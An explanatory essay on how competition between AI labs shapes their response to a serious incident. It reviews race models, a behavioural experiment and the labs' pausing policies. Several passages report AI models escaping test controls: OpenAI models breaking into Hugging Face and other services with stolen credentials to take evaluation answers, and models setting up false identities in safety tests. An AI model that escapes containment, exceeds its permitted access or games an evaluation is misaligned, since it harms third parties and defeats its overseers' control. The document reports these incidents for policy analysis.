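# How competition between AI labs shapes their response to a serious incident

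## How a race lowers safety: the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

A frontier lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In a serious incident, an AI system causes real harm, or acts outside its developer's control in a way that could have caused it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI models under test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. After such an incident, the lab must decide whether to continue at the same speed, usually without knowing what its rivals will do.

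A lab can slow down by pausing or by pacing. A pause halts some or all training or release of more capable models. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that pacing leaves training running but gives companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term more broadly and treats a temporary pause as the crudest way to pace.

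Either course takes time, and a rival that keeps going gains whatever the cautious lab gives up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back together, but anyone who holds back alone loses. Race dynamics is the general term for the pressure on developers to move faster or take less care because rivals might get ahead.

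*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses a short mathematical model to examine how strongly a race pushes teams to trade safety for speed, and what increases that pressure. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University released it as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016, the date usually given for it. The model includes only teams, with no labs or incidents.

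### The set-up

In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI, which is assumed to be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety precautions s, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so any increase in precautions lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

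In the model, the winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect these odds. A careless team that releases its AI first still counts as the winner, even if that AI causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and explains that at e = 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as disaster. Enmity need not involve dislike, since a market in which the first firm takes nearly everything would produce a high e even between companies on good terms.

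The last parameter, µ, is the upper limit of capability. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Since precautions run from 0 to 1, µ determines how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If µ is 10, most gaps in capability between teams are too wide to close by dropping precautions. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops its precautions will beat almost any team that keeps them.

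Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium need not be good for anyone. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, with one team cutting its safety slightly, the others cutting theirs in response, and so on until no team gains from a further cut.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would turn out to be.

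With nothing to tell the teams apart, all of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, which comes to se, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/µ. Against that, the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

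se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en)

Safety cannot exceed 1, so when µ/(en) is above 1, the teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. Otherwise, the risk is 1 − µ/(en).

The formula also shows why teams do not always cut safety to zero. The gain from overtaking a rival is se, which shrinks as s falls because winning is worth little if the AI will probably fail. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the teams stop cutting safety at s = 0.5, which still leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If µ = 2 instead, they do not cut safety at all.

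### When teams know where they stand

Now let each team know its own capability, which we can call x, but nobody else's. Armstrong and colleagues call this private information. A strong team is likely to win anyway, so for it a cut in safety mostly adds danger to a victory it already expected. A weak team seldom wins, so the same cut costs it little. Balancing gain against loss as before, they find

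s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. Precautions rise in proportion to capability, and the most capable team still wins.

For two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the rule becomes s = x/2. The higher of two random capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3. With no information, the same two teams would run no risk.

In the public-information case everyone knows everyone's capability, and what matters is the lead: how far the front-runner is ahead of the next developer. Call it Δ. Suppose the front-runner has safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The front-runner therefore takes precautions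 up to exactly that level:

safety of the leader = Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as e

When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives safety of 0.3, and a lead of 0.1 gives safety of 0.1, or a 90% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lets a leader with the same 0.3 lead raise its safety to 0.6, because the runner-up gives up sooner.

In the model, the leading lab can slow down to take more care, but only by as much as its lead. If it slows down further, the runner-up has a reason to overtake it.

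In this model, a leader that commits to full precautions can make disaster less likely even though it loses the race. Suppose there are only two teams, e is 1 and the lead is 0.1. If the leader keeps to full precautions, the runner-up can win by lowering its own to just under 0.9, and it has no reason to go lower. The risk of disaster is then about 10%, compared with 90% at equilibrium. But the leader gets nothing if it loses, so it has every reason to break its commitment. A third team close behind the runner-up would also raise the risk, because the two chasers would cut precautions to beat each other. Even so, a leader in this model can give up the win without making the world more dangerous, so an argument that a cautious lab "only loses ground" must also show that its caution increases the danger.

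For the two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, the lead is below 1 in three out of four races, and the disaster risk averaged over all possible leads is 5/12. The table shows the risk, calculated from the same formulas, when µ stays at 2 and other values change.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
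| 5 teams, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

### What makes the race more or less dangerous

Whenever the risk is above zero, lower enmity reduces it, and so does a higher µ. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much about µ, since the technology largely determines it. At most, they suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness gives a team little advantage.

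More competitors generally mean more danger. With no information and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60%. The exception occurs under private information when µ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, for example, the formulas give a risk of about 2% with two teams and about 0.5% with five. The exception is small, since it appears where the danger is already low.

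The effect of information surprised the authors. Teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, and at maximum enmity they are in most danger when they know every team's capability. Under private information, the winner is careless only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. Under public information, the winner is careless whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which happens much more often.

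When enmity and µ are both low, private information can become riskier than public information. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.2, the risk is about 72% with private information and about 35% with public information. A team can take more precautions if it sees that it has a modest lead over a rival that isn't very hostile, but not if it sees only its own low capability. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that labs should hide their progress. Real labs also don't fit neatly into any one of the model's three cases. They release products that anyone can measure but keep stronger systems to themselves. In mid-2026, for example, OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release.

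Armstrong and colleagues propose remedies that follow from the formulas. Building trust between groups and nations, sharing technologies or discoveries, and agreeing on common aims all lower enmity (e). Merging teams into joint projects lowers both enmity and the number of teams (n). They recommend encouraging information sharing when capability and enmity are both low, and secrecy when either is higher, but note that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

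Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also mention agreements that would move teams off the Nash equilibrium. Lower enmity changes what each team would choose on its own, whereas under an agreement a team must do something it would not choose alone, so the others need some reason to believe it will comply. The model does not include monitoring, penalties or a second round in which teams could punish a cheat.

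Bova and colleagues worked out how a contract could lower enmity. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing is then less bad, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes the loser also values. Suppose e = 1, the winner must give away half, and firms regard the money going to those causes as 40% as bad as disaster. Effective enmity falls to 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no firm is bound before its rivals are. But firms must trust that the eventual winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues concede that such a powerful company might be able to disrupt the courts meant to enforce the clause.

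### Where the model stops

Armstrong and colleagues intended the model to be simple and listed refinements they had left out, including imprecise knowledge of capabilities, uncertainty about how safe a project is, and levels of enmity that vary between teams. The last matters a good deal for frontier labs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, which implies much higher enmity (e) towards some rivals than others. A lab might be willing to slow down for a domestic competitor but not for a foreign one.

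The model's assumption that precautions only slow a team down is also debatable. Amodei argues in the same essay that good safety practices can benefit a company. He says that recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice told the companies they turned down that this was why, and that those companies then took more interest in the practice. If he is right, precautions slow a team less than the model assumes, and teams would take more of them than it predicts. But Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's strategy, and he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

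No one has measured µ or e for actual companies, so the percentages above illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The direction of the effects is more useful than their size. Close rivals and a winner-takes-all prize give a lab more to lose by being careful, and a comfortable lead gives it less.

The model leaves out how a race unfolds over time, which is its biggest gap for a lab that has just had an incident. Teams choose their precautions once, a single winner emerges, and its AI either works or causes a disaster that wipes out the value for everybody. Real labs release one AI system after another, and the lead can change between releases. The model has no accidents short of disaster, so no team learns partway through that the danger is greater than it thought. Teams also can't pause to fix a problem and then resume. Later models relax some of these assumptions. In Gan's *Prizes,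 Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), labs choose how fast to go. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms can stop altogether, though the race may run further if they can also resume.

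## What a serious incident changes for the racers

An incident could plausibly change several quantities in the 2016 model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not work through these cases, so what follows is reasoning from their formulas.

Suppose an incident convinces every team that precautions work only half as well as they thought, so that an AI built with precautions s succeeds with probability s/2. The leader still takes precautions of Δ/e, because the values of winning and losing both halve and the runner-up compares them as before. Only the risk of disaster changes, rising from 70% to 85% with a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity.

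The outcome is different if teams learn that a disaster would be worse than they thought. Enmity (e) measures how bad a team considers a rival's success, on a scale from 0 (its own success) to 1 (disaster), so a worse disaster lowers enmity. Suppose a team used to consider losing as bad as disaster, but now considers it halfway between winning and disaster. Its enmity falls from 1 to 0.5, and if its rival's does too, a leader with a narrow lead doubles its precautions.

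An incident could also raise enmity, since rivals who decide that the lab that caused it is careless will probably mind more if that lab wins. If customers, insurers or regulators start to punish carelessness, a team gains less by dropping precautions, which has much the same effect as a higher µ. Rivals can also learn from an incident what an unreleased system can do. That moves the race towards public information, which is usually more dangerous when enmity is high.

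A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger is real. These formulas alone don't determine whether it would increase or reduce precautions.

### Why a warning might change little

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a warning shot would leave the race mostly unchanged. Tan models two players, mainly with the United States and China in mind, who each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work. Waiting leaves more time for safety research, which raises π, the probability that the AGI is aligned with human values.

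Whoever deploys first pays a cost I and, if the AGI is aligned, collects its value V. The other player gets a share of that value, which Tan takes to be about zero. If the AGI is misaligned, both players suffer the same damage D. The payoffs are then:

deploying first = πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy = −(1 − π)D

The damage term, D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out. A player gains by going first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

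Suppose, for illustration, that V = 6, I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 10. Deploying first is worth −3 and letting the rival deploy is worth −5, so a rational player deploys even though it expects a loss. If a warning shot then convinces both players that the damage D would be 20, the payoffs fall to −8 and −10, but deploying first is still better by 2. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of V in which players deploy despite an expected loss. In this example, the warning shot widens it from 2–12 to 2–22.

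The race speeds up if each player thinks its own AI is safer. Each then expects a higher chance of disaster if its rival goes first, so the damage D no longer cancels out. The gain from going first rises by D × (π_self − π_rival), which Tan calls the saviour premium. A player that puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4 has a premium of 1 when D is 10, and 2 when D is 20. Both players can believe their own AI is safer, although at most one can be right. Tan reads public statements by Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk as examples of this belief. An incident at one lab seems well suited to strengthening the belief at the others.

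Tan treats a warning shot as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but a real incident is also evidence of how likely one is. The change in likelihood doesn't cancel out, because a misaligned AGI wins no prize. If π falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, V must exceed 4 instead of 2 for players to prefer going first. This eases the pressure only a little, since players would still deploy at an expected loss for any V between 4 and 34.

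Tan argues that a warning shot will work only if it is severe enough to make players and regulators change the payoffs. One way to change them is private liability, where a developer posts money before deployment and forfeits it for deploying without independent safety certification. Only the player that goes first risks this money, so it affects the choice between going first and coming second. To make that player weigh the damage to both sides, the liability would have to equal that damage, 2D, and Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum against a global catastrophe. Smaller sums would still help, particularly against disasters that people would survive. But a developer that expects to lose everything by coming second might deploy without certification anyway and forfeit the money.

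Tan would therefore combine liability with prize-sharing, for instance through a windfall clause. In the example, a player would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both players combined only if the loser received at least about 45% of the value. Tan thinks monitoring is useful while it shows that a rival is far from deployment. Near the end of the race it can backfire, because a player that learns its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system.

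### When higher risk can stop the race

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also studies a disaster that both sides would share, but finds that a high enough risk can stop the race, even between firms that care only about profit.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and a firm that pauses can start again. A firm's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions' preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The further the firm is above the threshold, the more likely a disaster generally is. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability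 at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β.

In this model, pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g. If both firms race instead, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, a larger amount. The firms' choices depend on how these two amounts compare with the effective hazard. This is a single rate of disaster that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, from one of the paper's examples.

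| Effective hazard | What is stable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Racing pays better than pacing even when both firms do it |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | Both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does |

An incident matters here only if it moves the firms' estimate of the hazard past one of the cutoffs. A rise from 0.1 to 0.4 changes nothing, while a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 makes pacing possible. Even then, a firm that is already racing has no reason to stop on its own.

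Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the difficulty with a hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead sits exactly on the safety threshold and slows to the pace of safety progress until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the firm that slowed down earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced throughout. The loss is about 1.5%, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will still race.

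The firms can sustain pacing with the threat that both will race forever once either stops pacing. At intermediate hazard, this threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. Faster progress on safety also helps by lowering both cutoffs, which fall to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9.

A frightening incident might still end restraint if it showed that safety was much further behind than anyone had thought. In the model, systems that are already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms lose growth while they wait for safety to catch up. If safety is too far behind, the wait isn't worth it and they keep racing. The model contains no incidents, so applying this result to one is an inference.

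### Seeing whether the rival has slowed down

So far, each firm could see the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A firm that races secretly can then build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is intermediate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough.

How short the delay must be depends on the danger. With the values in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that stays constant above the threshold, raising that hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 means pacing can continue despite a delay about seven times as long. A scare can therefore make up for some secrecy. To shorten the delay, Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a lab.

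Late news is a bigger problem when firms cannot restart. In *Racing to Ruin*, by the same two economists, stopping is permanent. When the risk is high compared with the profit from further development, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. In January 2026, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis similarly said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the problem is largely solved, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the news arrives late, the first to stop falls behind its still-growing rival and remains exposed to any disaster that rival causes, so each firm would rather stop second. This resembles a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in and the waiting harms both. In the paper's numerical example, racing forever becomes an equilibrium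 if news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, and disaster is then certain. When news is fast enough, the firms do stop, and the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

Firms may also suspect that a rival would never stop, whatever it saw. If they have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with a great deal of trust, two rational firms will almost certainly stop. At intermediate levels, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, and faster news about the rival can make things worse. A firm then loses less by racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops. Still faster news can reverse this effect by making it worthwhile to stop first.

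### Whether rivals believe the warning

These models assume the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. They may disagree after an incident, particularly if the evidence comes from a lab that would benefit if its rivals slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), from the International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem using two labs that each have a private system that warns of danger. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

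In the model, labs that fear losing their position wait for too high a level of risk before acting, so even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. This is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed). A lab that discloses its evidence selectively, to make the danger look more severe, can also lead its rival to doubt shared evidence in general. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it for itself.

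This suggests that the kind of incident matters as well as its severity. After a break-in at another company, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim has its own evidence, so rivals don't have to rely entirely on the responsible lab's account. When a near miss happens entirely inside a lab, outsiders may have only that lab's account. A rival with a similar model could try to reproduce the behaviour, but a rival that is well behind could not, and it also has the most to gain if the leader slows down alone.

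### How people behave in a simulated race

Equilibrium models describe what rational players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed 338 people playing two-player races. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

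*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used AI models as players, gives the full payoffs. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 if the rival chose Safe and 2.0 if the rival chose Unsafe. A player who chose Safe earned 1.0 and 0.6 in the same cases. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100, and tied players got 50 each.

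Only players who won or tied then risked losing everything they had earned. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

When the maximum risk was 90%, two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize at a 10% risk. When the maximum risk was 10%, there was no dilemma, because two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

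Fernández Domingos and Han committed before the study (pre-registered) to comparing the 60% and 90% groups. They expected less Unsafe play at 90% but found no significant difference (t = −0.01). Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The positive findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, which the researchers ran because they had found nothing in their planned tests. In the fullest version of that analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

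The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers excluded players' first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, each step behind slightly lowered the estimated odds.

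The experiment has no warning shot. The closest equivalent is the difference in risk between groups, but players faced that risk from the start. The risk was also private, whereas Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model both involve a disaster that hits both sides. In Tan's terms, the researchers raised private liability and left the prize unchanged, and they detected no change in behaviour between 60% and 90% risk. This gives some support to Tan's view that liability needs to be combined with prize-sharing.

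Experiments with paid participants can show that people match a rival's risk-taking even when they have no investors to satisfy and no beliefs about AI at stake, but not how strongly a company would do the same. A lab's decision passes through executives, a board, safety staff and lawyers, often over weeks, and the lab may have to answer to a government afterwards. A lab also rarely sees its rivals' precautions as clearly as the players saw each other's moves. Pham and colleagues found that a model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the state of the race, so AI models are not an easy substitute for human participants.

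### Where the models disagree

The main disagreement is over what happens if one side waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so waiting achieves nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, because the risk depends on the most capable system. The rival may also have its own reason to slow down once it catches up.

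Using the earlier numbers for Tan's model, suppose both players could agree to wait until π reached 0.9, with an equal chance of being the one to deploy. Each would expect a payoff of 1.2, which is 5.2 more than the −4 they would expect if one of them deployed now. If a warning shot doubles D to 20, the gain from such an agreement rises to 9.2 for each player, though each still has as strong a reason to go first as before.

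*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about states racing to build superintelligence, argues that such an agreement could hold. It describes the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that a side that expects the other to cooperate prefers to cooperate too. The worse the outcome of a race, the less sure each side needs to be that the other will cooperate, so verification could be far from perfect. Tan objects to a similar model, which Abraham, Kavner and Moon published at RAND in 2025, because it describes players who have not started racing. Once a race is under way, Tan argues, each player must assume that its rival will keep accelerating.

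The models also differ on what happens to the loser. In Tan's model the loser gets almost nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's the follower keeps earning and can catch up. Frontier labs currently look more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since several of them sell competing models and either make a profit or hope to. But a lab that expects AI to take over AI research soon may believe that the next lead will be permanent. Tan's model then describes that lab's incentives better, whether or not the belief is true.

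## Pausing alone: the argument that it cedes ground, and OpenAI's test of it

A lab that expects the next lead to be permanent has a selfish reason to keep going after an incident. In public, labs more often give an unselfish one: if they stopped alone, less careful companies would move to the front and everyone would be in more danger. The argument rests on four claims:

- Rivals would keep their speed while the cautious lab waited.
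- Those rivals are less careful.
- Whoever is ahead largely decides how the technology turns out.
- One lab's pause would not persuade rivals or governments to slow down.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If rivals are just as careful, for example, a pause changes which company is in front but not how dangerous the race is.

### The argument in the labs' own words and rules

Most of the argument appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic writes that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but one that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A lab could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other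 developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Anthropic had already changed its rules for this reason. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it had pledged to stop training a model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

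Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the change as Anthropic going back on its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends the change, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On that reading, the old pledge already depended on what rivals did, and outsiders could never have relied on it in a close race.

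Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay in two cases. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

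The first commitment closely resembles how the leader behaves in the 2016 race model, taking only as much care as its lead allows. Neither commitment covers a close race against careless rivals, the situation in which that model predicts the most danger. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

A clause in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The clause covers safeguards, not speed, but a lab that needs fewer safeguards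 can usually release a model sooner.

### Objections to each claim

The clearest evidence that rivals would not slow down if one lab paused comes from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. But the episode doesn't show how labs would respond if a leading competitor actually stopped, because none did.

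A lab six months ahead of its nearest careless rival could pause for three months and still be in front, even if the rival kept going. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one.

Each lab may believe that its rivals are less careful, as Felstead notes, which makes the claim harder to defend. In cyber tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 cases of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models doing things they had no permission to do, such as trying to set up false identities online. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The counts can't be used to rank the companies because they depend on how the institute tested each model, but they give an outsider little reason to trust either lab's belief that it is the more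 careful one.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted his post and one by Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, who wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. If no lab has an adequate plan, it matters much less which one builds superintelligence first.

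Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether being ahead is worth anything, since companies can race hard even when the contest doesn't reward speed. Grace imagines several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. A city learns nothing about what is inside its own horse by seeing its neighbour do this. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view in September, saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

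The Trojan horse image has a weakness, because the soldiers in a neighbour's horse attack the neighbour first, whereas one company's misaligned AI could harm everybody. If a rival is certain to build it anyway, holding back doesn't protect the cautious lab, which is the point of Tan's cancellation effect. Grace's essay is more persuasive when it questions that certainty, arguing that people who assume their rivals are committed to winning give up on coordination without trying it.

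A pause could also change what rivals and governments do. A company that gives up revenue to pause offers stronger evidence of danger than one that only publishes a warning. If it asked other labs to join and let outsiders check that it had stopped, it would put pressure on the executives who have said they would stop if everyone did. The pause might give politicians a reason to regulate.

But those executives promised to stop only if all their competitors did, and one lab's pause cannot meet that condition. A lab can probably make the gesture only once, because if nobody follows and it starts again, its next warning will carry less weight. A lab that pauses alone does at least face little legal risk, since the relevant US antitrust law, as Felstead explains, targets agreements between competitors.

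### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is the closest thing to a test of these claims. In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The models used stolen credentials and other exploits to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the evaluation's answers. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The models also hacked four other services.

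OpenAI investigated with help from outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also studied the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

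Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, before the breach, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These signs involved no harm to Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not slow down in time to prevent the breach.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described which work the company had stopped. Much of that work involved reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for good results.

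| Work | What OpenAI did | Position on 18 August |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Stopped them immediately after the incident | Some had resumed under new controls |
| RL training on the latest models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks | Pause over |
| Largest planned frontier RL run | Put it on hold | Still on hold |
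| Work involving Astra, an upcoming model, or cyber models | Required the strictest security | Many workloads still on hold |
| Smaller training runs and customer products | Continued | Continuing |

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which will keep using compute after the pauses end. It estimates that monitoring requires extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (inference means running an existing model). If that extra compute must come from a fixed supply, the lab can do about a sixth less monitored work than before. A rival without such monitoring could use that compute to make its models more capable.

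The new system also makes small pauses routine. When it raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity, without having to decide each time whether a pause is worth falling behind competitors.

The breach was only one reason for the slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which had played no part in the breach. A model with that rating can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development, so OpenAI was partly following an existing rule. In the same document, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework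 before any model became Critical, but was still rewriting it on 18 August.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it had stopped some research runs immediately after the breach. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, its staff were also talking publicly about slowing research, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It's hard to say how long the slowdown would have lasted without Astra.

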